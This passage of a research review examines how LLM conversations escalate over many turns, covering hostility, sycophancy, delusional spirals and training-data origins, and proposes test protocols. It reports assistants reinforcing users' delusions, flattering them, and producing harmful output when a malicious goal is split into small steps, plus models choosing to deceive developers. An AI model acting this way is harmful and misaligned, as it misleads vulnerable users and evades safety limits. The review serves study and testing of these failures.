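"Resistance" is also only a label for the differences between three models, which come from two families and may differ in other ways. The instructions allowed each simulated user to "escalate slightly", so the worst outbursts were unlikely. The user's quarrel was with an employee, a partner or a neighbour, so a falling score can mean that the user is growing angrier at that person while staying polite to the assistant.

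The printed example also raises doubts about the judging. Two conversations with the same manager scored −1 under the standard prompt and +2 under the nonviolent one, yet in the abridged transcripts both end with the manager still worried about how seriously the employee will take things. The averages over 500 conversations are more trustworthy than any single score, but human raters should have checked a sample.

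### A protocol for a live test

None of these experiments tests an assistant in its default role with a persistently hostile user who can react to its replies. Such a test would need several versions of the same conversation to separate the effects of rudeness, rejection and length, each of which can change an assistant's tone.

| Version | What the user does | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
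| Scripted hostile | Sends fixed messages that move from civil to abusive | Differences between assistants facing the same abuse |
| Adaptive hostile | Starts civil, has a short temper and answers each reply | Effects of the assistant's replies on the user |
| Polite rejection | Says that each answer is wrong, without insults | Rudeness from rejection |
| Neutral | Writes "Continue" or asks an ordinary follow-up question | Hostility from length |
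| Hidden replies | Repeats the scripted version without the assistant's earlier replies in its input | The user's words from the assistant's own |

Each conversation should run for 30 exchanges, or 60 turns. Gemma broke down within eight, but Microsoft reported Bing's problems in conversations of 15 or more questions, so a shorter test could miss a gradual change. Half of the tasks should be solvable and half unsolvable, so that some of the user's complaints are fair. The researchers should add no instructions about the assistant's manner and keep the whole conversation in its input.

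At least three models should play the adaptive user, because the choice of simulator mattered a lot in Sun and colleagues' results. One should lack the usual training in politeness. A smaller group of human volunteers, warned that they may get rude replies, could then show which simulator behaves most like a person.

The script should also include equally strong insults at the 5th, 15th and 25th exchanges. An assistant that answers all three with the same mild sarcasm is reciprocating but not escalating. If its answer to the third is much nastier than its answer to the first, the long quarrel has made it less restrained.

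For blind scoring, raters should get the replies in random order, without the model's name, the version or the turn number. The user's message would often reveal the version, so one group of raters should see the reply alone. Another group should see it with the preceding message, because some sarcasm is only recognisable in context. Both groups should score hostility towards the user separately from distress. If a model does the scoring, people should check a sample, especially replies that often say "you", because Yue and Vance found that a model could mistake these for toxicity.

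When an assistant calmly ends a conversation, the test should stop and record the ending. The analysis should count the missing replies as civil, because leaving them out would make the late turns look better or worse depending on which assistants had ended their conversations early.

The main measure of whether the assistant escalates compares early and late replies in two versions:

$$\Delta = (h^{\text{hostile}}_{\text{late}} - h^{\text{hostile}}_{\text{early}}) - (h^{\text{polite}}_{\text{late}} - h^{\text{polite}}_{\text{early}}).$$

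Here $h$ is the share of replies that insult, mock or threaten the user, "hostile" is the scripted hostile version and "polite" is polite rejection. In an invented example, $h$ rises from 1% to 6% with the hostile user and from 1% to 2% with the polite one, so $\Delta$ is 4 percentage points. A reasonable rule, fixed before the test, would be to call the result escalation if $\Delta$ is at least 2 points, its 95% interval excludes zero, and the repeated insults also get harsher answers over time. The interval has to treat each conversation as one unit, because replies in the same chat resemble each other. Showing that a model stays calm also takes many conversations. If about 300 hostile conversations contained no hostile replies, the true share of conversations with at least one hostile reply would be below 1%, with 95% confidence.

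To test for mutual driving, the researchers also copy the conversation at the 10th and 20th exchanges of the adaptive version. In one copy, they replace the assistant's last reply with a contemptuous one that contains the same information, then compare what the user writes next in the two copies. They do the same with the user's last message to measure its effect on the assistant's next reply.

Suppose that each extra point of hostility from the user adds $a$ points to the assistant's next reply, and each extra point from the assistant adds $b$ points to the user's next message. A round trip then multiplies the hostility by $ab$. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$, a four-point insult from the user adds 0.32 points to their next message, and the effect soon fades. The two sides affect each other, but the hostility doesn't escalate. It escalates only if $ab$ is above 1, and if $a$ is zero there is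 no loop, however large $b$ is. This simple model leaves out each side's reaction to its own earlier messages. Gemma's earlier replies had a large effect on it, so an assistant with a low $a$ could still fail the test when its replies are visible and pass when they are hidden.

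## Testing long chats for escalating agreement

Agreement can escalate too, if a user's enthusiasm makes an assistant warmer and that warmth makes the user more certain. Most research covers only the assistant's half of this loop, called sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify.

### Debates that end in mutual praise

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty, school uniforms and a four-day working week. They told each model that it was in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and gave the two models opposite opinions. Each debate ran for 20 turns, between two copies of one model or two different models.

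The debates became friendlier. If the models had learned from real forums to turn disagreements into quarrels, that habit could have shown here. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each message. Agreement scores ranged from −1 (rejects the previous turn) to 1 (endorses it), and the other scores ranged from 0 to 1.

| Average score | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.279 | 0.688 |
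| Rebuttal | 0.157 | 0.061 |
| Elaboration of the other side's point | 0.156 | 0.354 |
| Negativity | 0.311 | 0.128 |
| Positivity | 0.156 | 0.479 |
| Hedging | 0.387 | 0.098 |

Agreement was above zero from the start, even though the models had to defend opposite sides. It then rose for all six models whose results were reported separately, while flattery rose for only three of them.

| Model | Agreement, early to late | Flattery, early to late | Social talk with no argument, early to late |
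|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.490 to 0.848 | 0.354 to 0.532 | 0.015 to 0.506 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.373 to 0.798 | 0.336 to 0.540 | 0.025 to 0.430 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.146 to 0.842 | 0.352 to 0.535 | 0.013 to 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.115 to 0.533 | 0.350 to 0.165 | 0.024 to 0.270 |
| Nemotron | 0.796 to 0.904 | 0.404 to 0.281 | 0.016 to 0.314 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.123 to 0.358 | 0.352 to 0.145 | 0.033 to 0.108 |

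A debate about school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite illustrates the first two rows. Gemini began by expressing mild appreciation, and GPT did the same. By the later turns, Gemini was repeatedly calling GPT's thoughtfulness and dedication "truly inspiring", GPT was thanking it for an "enriching exchange", and neither was adding much about uniforms.

Some of this may come from the set-up. The models had no opinion to defend except the one in their instructions, and the effect of an instruction can fade, as happened with the instruction to be sarcastic in two of Reani and colleagues' three models. The models also had to keep writing for 20 turns, whereas two people who had settled their differences by turn 8 would end the conversation. By the end, about half of GPT-4o mini's output was social talk.

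The models' stated opinions changed less uniformly than their tone. After every turn, Ko and Geiping had each model rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. GPT, Gemini and Qwen tended to move towards the middle, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. In a separate set of debates where no model had a side, each settled at its own level instead of growing steadily more extreme. In the uniforms debate, praise did lead to more praise, but these ratings are evidence that models don't generally talk each other into extreme positions.

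### How one model pulls another

Ko and Geiping also measured how much a model's messages changed with a different partner. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar messages lie close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. When copies of the same model talked to each other, their messages tended to end up in a region characteristic of that model, which the researchers call an attractor.

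Let $s_A$ be the point where model A ends when it debates a copy of itself, $s_B$ the same for model B, and $m_A$ the point where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it went the whole way in that direction. For example, on a line where A normally ends at 0 and B at 10, if A ends at 3 when it debates B, the pull on A is 0.3.

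Claude Haiku moved least, averaging 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, averaging 0.67. The models also moved sideways by about 0.8 of the distance between the two usual endpoints, though most of that movement was no larger than the ordinary variation between topics. The pull is therefore a real tendency, but it accounts for only part of where a debate ends up.

The pull also showed in flattery and agreement. Gemini Flash Lite raised its partners' flattery by 0.116 compared with when those partners debated themselves, and Grok lowered its partners' agreement by 0.278. Ko and Geiping changed the partner but kept the topics and instructions the same, so this is fairly good evidence that one speaker's manner affects the other's. It doesn't show that a human user would respond the same way.

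Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning phones, Haiku asked whether the two models had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini responded to this warning about too much agreement by agreeing again, calling it "a critical metacognitive insight".

The agreement scores all come from one model, GPT-OSS-20B. If it tends to score thanks as agreement, a debate that ends in pleasantries will seem to end in agreement. Word overlap between consecutive turns can be measured without a judge. On a scale where 1 means the same wording, it rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. This shows that the messages became more repetitive, but a model can repeat itself without agreeing with anyone. A better check would be to have people rate a sample of early and late messages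 without knowing which were which.

### A trusting user and two versions of ChatGPT

This kind of warmth is riskier for a user who already half believes something false. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to such a user. The Princeton team had another model, Kimi K2, play the user without a script. Its role was a trusting "seeker" who could be led into delusional thinking but was not supposed to start it. The 14 opening messages included conspiracy theories, signs of mania and loose scientific speculation.

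The team ran each opening four times, testing ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the ordinary chat website and the programming interface that developers use. This gave 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Research assistants copied every website message by hand. Two of them graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, reinforcing delusions, raising the emotional or narrative stakes, and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushback, calming things down, changing the subject, and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the table gives the average total per reply.

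| | 4o, programming interface | 4o, website | 5, programming interface | 5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Raising the stakes | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushback | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

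ChatGPT-5 did much better than ChatGPT-4o in both settings. ChatGPT-4o did considerably worse through the programming interface than on the website, even though OpenAI offered the interface version for studying the website's behaviour. The differences between ChatGPT-5's two columns are too small to mean much with only 14 conversations in each.

Kirgis and colleagues write that ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. That slightly overstates the result, because the average of 0.78 per turn adds up the strengths of the behaviours instead of counting them. If every behaviour had the maximum strength of 3, there would be only about one for every four replies.

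The averages don't show how the models' behavior changed during a chat. On the website, the two models reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation to a similar degree in the first few exchanges, then diverged sharply in the second half. ChatGPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o had recommended professional help early on but "after around turn 7 it switched and started to escalate rapidly". A test that stopped after five exchanges would have missed most of the difference.

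The graders often disagreed about how sycophantic individual replies were. Their scores correlated at only 0.21, and each grader's scores correlated more strongly with GPT-5's scores for the same replies (0.38 and 0.42). Praise is evidently hard to score consistently, for people as well as models. The large differences between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 appeared regardless of who graded the replies.

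The results may also become outdated quickly. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark tested ChatGPT-5 through the same programming interface and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. The October test found more protective behaviour than harmful. Different teams ran the two tests, but ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed, so an unannounced update to ChatGPT-5 is the most likely explanation.

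### Whether the user and the chatbot drive each other

Kimi K2's instructions made it easy to lead, so the audit can't show whether real users follow a chatbot's lead. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for influence in both directions between user and chatbot, using 390,447 real messages from the chats of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much a delusional message raised the chance of another one from either side, and how quickly the effect faded.

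| Path of influence | Strength coefficient | Half-life, in messages by the influenced side | Average effect over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The effects are in log-odds, so an average of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of a delusional message. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect overall. Soligo and colleagues found something similar in Gemma, whose earlier replies contributed to its distress. In both cases, an assistant that stopped mirroring the user could still build on its own earlier messages.

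Leaving out the chatbot's influence on the user made the statistical model fit clearly worse ($p < 0.001$), as expected if the user and chatbot influence each other. But the labelling may exaggerate every estimated influence, because the labelling model's input included the three messages before the one it was labelling. A delusional message could therefore make it label an ambiguous reply as delusional too. The topic could have a similar effect, since a long discussion of a mystical theory would produce many delusional messages from both sides even if neither was influencing the other. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causation from a sequence of messages, and argue that provoking such episodes in an experiment would be unethical.

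Most of the 19 people came through a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots, so the logs can't show how often such loops occur. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages to a similar group of 19 users. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether that is unusual.

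### Harmful requests in small steps

An assistant can also go along with a user who wants something dangerous. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) tested this with 132 malicious goals. In the single-turn version, the user asked for everything at once. In the multi-turn version, a simulated user followed a plan, usually with about four steps, and based each request on the assistant's previous reply. The safety classifier WildGuard then checked whether the assistant had produced anything harmful in pursuit of the goal.

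| Assistant | Harmful when asked at once | Harmful over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

For GPT-5-mini, the number rose from 0 of the 132 goals to 19. The extra chances to give a harmful reply in a longer conversation can't account for the gap. If Llama had an independent 9.85% chance of giving a harmful reply at each of four steps, about 34% of the conversations would contain one.

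This measure counts conversations rather than scoring harm at each turn, so it can't show that an assistant becomes more willing to comply as a chat goes on. The assistant may comply because each step looks more innocent than the whole goal. A useful control would be to send the last step in a new chat, with the necessary details from earlier replies pasted in as the user's own notes. If the assistant refused there but complied at the end of the long conversation, the history of cooperation would be a likelier cause than the wording. Most of Guo and colleagues' paper focuses on preventing harm with TrajSafe, a monitor that steers the assistant during the chat.

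The gap between short and long tests is smaller in conversations about medicine. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found sycophancy in 6.99% of multi-turn responses and 2.53% of single-turn ones, though one model, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both.

### Why a rudeness detector would miss it

Reciprocity can drive both hostility in a thread and escalating agreement in a chat, but the visible signs are nearly opposite. Hostile threads contain accusations and pointed questions, while the debates about uniforms and phones contained thanks, compliments and restatements of what the other side had just written.

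A program that scores rudeness would therefore give such a conversation lower scores as it went on. In Ko and Geiping's debates, negativity fell by more than half, and thanks, which tended to precede civility on Wikipedia, became more common. Hedging, however, is one of the old cues that points the same way in both settings. Hedges were more common in Wikipedia threads that stayed civil, and they almost disappeared from the debates as the models came to agree. Because a loss of hedging could mean growing anger or growing certainty, it would be useful only alongside some measure of tone.

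Agreement may also last longer than hostility. Frustrated ChatGPT users often leave, which ends the quarrel, but conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and expressed more affection.

### Settling a dispute or running away with it

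Agreement should often grow during a good conversation, because once one person accepts another's sound point, they have less left to argue about. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that even a model's deference to a mistaken user is partly an overreaction to new information, not only an attempt to please.

Researchers gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic factual questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They followed the user's false belief about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. If they had been agreeing just to please the user, they should have agreed less often when the user wouldn't see the answer.

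Their results also show why a low sycophancy score isn't always good. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but it was also harder to correct. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet.

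An assistant's agreement is evidence for a theory only if the assistant is more likely to agree with a true theory than a false one. Suppose a user thinks a theory is three times as likely to be true as false, and treats each "yes" from an assistant as doubling those odds. After four yeses, the odds are 48 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. If the assistant would have agreed just as readily with a false theory, the user has learned nothing and should still be at 75%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) formally describes this error as treating evidence chosen to fit a belief as if it were independent of that belief. In simulations for *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), some perfectly logical users who didn't suspect flattery became nearly certain of something false.

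Many existing tests don't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. According to *FIGS* (2026), one earlier benchmark counts any change of answer as sycophancy, and another can count deserved warmth as a failure. *FIGS* scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's change of mind with the change the evidence would justify under the rules of probability.

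A practical test would be to plant sound and unsound claims of similar difficulty early and late in the same conversation. Let $g$ be the share of sound claims that the assistant accepts and $u$ the share of unsound ones. The difference $g - u$ measures how well it tells them apart. For example, an assistant might start with $g$ at 80% and $u$ at 10%, a gap of 70 points. If the rates end at 90% and 15%, the assistant has become more agreeable, but the gap has grown to 75 points. If they end at 95% and 70%, the gap has shrunk to 25 points, and the assistant's agreement is only weak evidence that a claim is sound. Results should also include both rates, because an assistant that rejects nearly everything would have a small gap too.

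Testers should also present the claims from late in the chat to the assistant in a new chat, and at the end of an equally long chat without praise. Comparing the results would help separate the effects of the claims, the length and the praise. Either side should be able to end the conversation, because two speakers who have settled a dispute but have to keep writing may have little left to say except thanks.

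## Tracing the behaviour to training data

Some assistants become distressed or increasingly agreeable in long chats, and models playing characters write insults and threats. The resemblance to comment threads doesn't by itself show where these behaviours came from, though the threads are an obvious possible source because they contain all of them and models are trained on them.

Researchers can compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with the post-trained version of the same model. If both escalate when they continue the same threads, post-training didn't create the behaviour. Forum text still might not be the source, since base models are also trained on novels, interviews and film scripts. Researchers would therefore also have to train otherwise identical models on different shares of forum text and see whether escalation rises with the share. If forum text is the source,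 patterns in the training threads, such as pointed questions tending to precede attacks, should also appear in the models' output.

### Chatbots that learned from Reddit

In *Just Say No*, an early study from before ChatGPT, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared chatbots with the people they learned from. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019 and had two models write the next comment. One was DialoGPT, a small model trained on 147 million Reddit threads. The other was GPT-3, prompted to treat the text as a Reddit conversation. Crowdworkers judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the comments before it.

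Reddit users agreed with 41.6% of offensive comments but only 12.9% of inoffensive ones. Both models were also almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with inoffensive ones, compared with about three times for the users. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment usually don't answer it, so most of those who reply support it. If so, a chatbot learns from a self-selected group and applies what it has learned to every message, because it has to answer them all.

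This is better evidence about agreement than about quarrels. Many of the offensive comments attacked women, religious people or some other group, and a reply that endorses such a comment doesn't escalate a conflict between the two speakers. The study also had no comparison model trained without Reddit, so it shows that the models' behaviour resembled their training data in one respect, but not that Reddit caused the behaviour.

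DialoGPT's developers had already removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, but crowdworkers still found 179 of its 2,000 replies offensive. Only 3% of these offensive replies contained a word or phrase from a list of profanities, compared with 66% of the users' offensive replies. The filter seems to have reduced the model's profanity more than the offensive attitudes in its replies.

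Baheti and colleagues then tried two fixes. For the first, they trained DialoGPT further on inoffensive replies that took no side. For the second, they attached labels such as "safe" to the training replies so that they could ask for that label later. They compared the resulting models with Blender, a larger Facebook chatbot trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on 5,000 polite conversations. Two people judged the replies to 250 offensive threads.

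| Model | Replies that agreed | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe and neutral replies | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, trained with labels | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Blender | 26.0% | 13.6% |

The further training reduced agreement by a fifth, but the difference was only ten replies out of 250 and could be due to chance. Blender was the least offensive and the most agreeable, often opening with phrases like "I know right?". Its polite training may have replaced rudeness with agreement. The comparison can't establish this, because Blender was also about eight times the size of DialoGPT and was trained on more Reddit data.

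These rates are out of date, because developers no longer build assistants mainly from Reddit replies and post-training has grown. The open recipe used in one of the 2026 studies below contains 2.15 million example conversations, compared with Blender's 5,000. But the selection effect may well persist in current training data, because people still choose which comments to answer.

### More toxic text, easier to remove

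In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding hostile text to pretraining data instead of taking the obvious step of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained each version twice. They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity and had the models continue 3,000 passages from the ToxiGen collection, about half of them hostile to some group of people. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

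| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text, without further training.

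Before any treatment, the model with 4chan in its training data was 8 points more toxic than the model without it. After DPO, it was 11 points less toxic. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of forum text depending on whether they tested only the base models or only the post-trained ones.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts than internal dimensions, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

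$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

If a model's representation of toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with its representation of informal language, reducing toxicity by one unit also reduces informality by 0.8, so a developer can't remove much toxicity without damaging ordinary writing. In a toy model, a concept overlapped less with others as the training data included more examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers could also detect toxicity from the model's internal activity somewhat more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

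Strong steering harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, especially in the version with 4chan, so the score of 2.63 overstates how well the method works. Weak steering did almost no such harm and still showed a large advantage. The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, depending on the method. These results all come from a very small model continuing passages, and 4chan is a poor substitute for threads that start politely and then escalate.

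### Other experiments with the training data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model was tested before and after identical post-training, on questions that offered a choice between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, a model trained without most text about AI chose it 31% of the time, and a model trained on extra stories about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time and the model trained on extra stories still chose it 9% of the time.

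Pretraining can therefore have effects that persist after post-training. But a fourth model, trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI, fell from 51% to below the ordinary model's rate after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described. If so, more quarrels in the training data could in principle produce a calmer assistant.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applies the same fine-tuning to models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data, so any later difference between them must come from pretraining. This design would work well for studying forum threads.

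Studies that do use social media text have mostly tested something other than escalation. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued training Llama 3 8B on mixtures of tweets and then repeated a short round of instruction training. Replacing long, unpopular tweets with short, popular ones lowered the model's agreeableness score on a personality questionnaire from 75.3 to 64.3 and raised its psychopathy score from 39.7 to 75.7. But the original model had scored 2.2 for psychopathy, so even the supposedly harmless tweets and retraining had a large effect. When the researchers sorted tweets by the quality of their content instead, the worst tweets produced the highest agreeableness score. The questionnaire also doesn't measure how the model responds to an angry user.

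*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) is closer to the subject because it uses ChangeMyView, the forum behind the main Reddit collection of derailed threads. The researchers trained a base model, Qwen-2-7B, on 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic. In some versions, the training prompt asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five such prompts produced a less harassing model than a baseline did. A plausible reason is that the instruction accounts for the rudeness, so the model learns less of it as a default. If so, the effect of training on a hostile thread may depend on whether the surrounding text marks it as hostile.

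A habit that first appears in post-training may still come from a forum, because some developers train a reward model, which scores a chat model's answers, on what forum users liked. *KARMA* (2026) compares this indirect exposure to Reddit with direct training on Reddit text, and predicts that the indirect exposure will have fewer bad side effects. It also warns that Reddit's echo chambers can reward agreement over accuracy.

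### The same opening before and after post-training

Soligo and colleagues had found that Gemma's replies expressed despair when users kept rejecting its answers. Base models are hard to test in a chat because they haven't learned to take turns, so the researchers gave base and post-trained models the same unfinished replies to continue. They took 20 distressed replies from Gemma and cut each off where the emotional language began. They also cut the replies to number puzzles after 20 tokens (words or parts of words), before any emotion appeared. Claude paraphrased the fragments so that Gemma's style would not skew the results.

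The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved much alike on the puzzles, with average frustration no higher than 1.5 out of 10. Post-training made them diverge. Gemma's base model became strongly negative in 2% of its continuations of the neutral fragments and its post-trained version in 6%, while the post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. Gemma's tendency to despair therefore seems to come more from its post-training than from unusually gloomy pretraining data. Google hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to identify which part of the post-training was responsible.

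On ordinary text questions, where the fragment was already emotional, the base models also produced some strongly negative continuations, from 5% for Qwen to 14% for OLMo. Pretraining evidently gives models the ability to express despair, and post-training makes them more or less likely to do so.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on toxic and non-toxic text fragments.

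| Model | Toxicity after toxic text | Toxicity after non-toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 79.26% | 4.67% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but they can't be, because the highest expected score it gives for the Llama base model is only 0.84 out of 1. They are more likely the share of fragments that led to a toxic continuation, which is what the measure's name usually means.

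Post-training made both models less toxic, but their output still depended heavily on the tone of the fragment. The gap between continuations of toxic and non-toxic fragments shrank from 78 points to 60 for Llama, but only from 78 to 75 for Mistral. Many of the fragments stop in the middle of an obscene sentence, so the models were completing somebody else's sentence, not replying to an insult. In one printed continuation, the model finishes an insult with an obscenity and then adds, "I can't engage with that kind of language."

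### Composure lost through harmless-looking data

Post-training can also make a model's replies despairing or hostile when the training examples are neither. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports an automated search for small datasets, of about 150 questions and answers each, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in other contexts. The search found 1,279 datasets that made Qwen3-1.7B more likely to respond to a hostile user with despair or hostility. After training on one of them, which consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, the model answered criticism with repetitive apologies.

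These datasets came from a deliberate search, so the number doesn't show how often developers create the problem by accident. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. But they mean that an assistant can have an outburst without a matching one anywhere in its post-training data, so searching the data for angry messages could miss the cause.

### How far assistants drift from their default

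If post-training makes the patient assistant one character among many, a long chat might let other characters back in. Lu and colleagues looked for this inside three open models. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each character. They then did the same for the model's default manner. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average character:

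$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}.$$

The higher a reply scores along $v$, the more it resembles the default assistant internally, rather than the other characters. Base models pushed towards the assistant end more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant therefore seems to draw on humans in the pretraining data, as the furious motorist that ChatGPT played presumably did.

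The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users. In coding and writing chats, the assistants drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved much further from the default. This happened with all three assistants and all three simulated users.

The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the assistant had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the assistant's earlier position. That may be right, but these figures aren't enough to establish it. The conversations covered four very different subjects, so some of the predictive power may come from differences between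 subjects, such as therapy and coding. Consecutive messages in one chat are also usually alike, so the latest one would predict the change poorly in any case. Adding the assistant's previous position to the regression would show whether that position has an effect of its own.

To hold the models in place, the researchers used a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the network, it replaces the internal activity $h$ with

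$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0),$$

where $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position along the axis (with $v$ scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and a reply is at 3, the formula moves it up to 5. If it is at 7, nothing changes.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tried to get a harmful answer by assigning the model a character. It did not lower scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions or emotional intelligence. There is less evidence for long chats, only a few replayed conversations. In one, the uncapped Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You're not losing touch with reality". The capped version hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

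Lu and colleagues didn't measure hostility, and a character's distance from the default assistant doesn't show how harmful it is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Capping might keep an assistant from becoming a sarcastic character, but it might do little about excessive apology or agreement, which can occur well within the assistant's usual manner.

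### Three explanations

An assistant might escalate because it is imitating comment threads, from which it learned how people behave in a quarrel. It might instead appease users because it learned in post-training that apologising and agreeing earn better ratings. Or it might be continuing the tone of the text in front of it, whatever the source. These explanations lead to different predictions, although all three can be partly true and models also learn in pretraining to continue a tone.

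| What the user sends | Imitation of threads | Learned appeasement | Continuation of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civil but pointed question | Some hostility, now or a few turns later | Apology or agreement | A civil reply |
| An insult to the assistant | An insult in return | Apology or agreement | A rude reply |
| A polite request to summarise somebody else's quarrel | Little change | Little change | A ruder reply |

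The best-supported explanation so far is that models copy the tone of the text in their context. In Soligo and colleagues' earlier test, hiding Gemma's previous replies sharply reduced its strong distress, even though its training was unchanged. The results with toxic fragments also support this explanation. However, copying alone doesn't easily explain why models given sarcastic personas drifted back to their default, since their own sarcastic replies were in context.

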